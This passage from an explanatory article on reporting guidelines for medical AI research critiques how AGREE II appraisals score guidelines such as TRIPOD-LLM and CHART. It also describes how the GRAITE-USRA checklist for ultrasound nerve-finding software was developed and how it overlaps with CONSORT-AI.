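The low scores are probably a fair warning, but the high ones do not distinguish well between methods. TRIPOD-LLM scored 98% for rigour with a survey of 26 people in a single reported round, while CHART scored 89% with a survey of 531 people over two rounds. AGREE II was also designed for guidelines that advise doctors on treatment, so the appraisal criticises TRIPOD+AI for not clearly presenting the options for managing a health condition, which reporting guidelines are not meant to do.

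Many of the newer guidelines serve one specialty. *Guidance for reporting artificial intelligence technology evaluations for ultrasound scanning* (Zhang, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) presents GRAITE-USRA, a guideline for AI that helps anaesthetists find nerves on an ultrasound image before injecting a local anaesthetic. In 2024 the team had found 33 reporting guidelines for medical AI, 11 of them for particular specialties. It wrote another because none covered matters such as the scanning protocol and the skill of the person holding the probe, which can determine whether the software gets a usable image.

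The survey panel had 67 experts in its first round and 63 in its second. An item needed 75% of them to answer "definitely include", a strict threshold that suits a minimum list. Only 23 of the 46 candidates met it. The steering group still added the other 23 to the draft, because at least 71% of the panel had rated each one "definitely" or "probably" include. A meeting of 25 people then merged some of the items, which left 40 on the list.

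The finished GRAITE-USRA checklist has items on the protocol, the operators' experience and the software's version. Its methods and results sections cover harm to patients but not performance errors, so it cannot replace CONSORT-AI. A team reporting a randomised trial of nerve-finding software would have to work through 30 items from CONSORT 2025, 14 from CONSORT-AI and 40 from GRAITE-USRA, or 84 in total. Many would cover the same facts, such as the funding and the entry criteria.

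The 65-trial review suggests that journals' submission websites ask authors what type of study they did and give them the matching checklist to complete, so that authors don't have to find the right one themselves. Editors would still have to decide which of several overlapping checklists the website should offer, and someone would have to read the answers.
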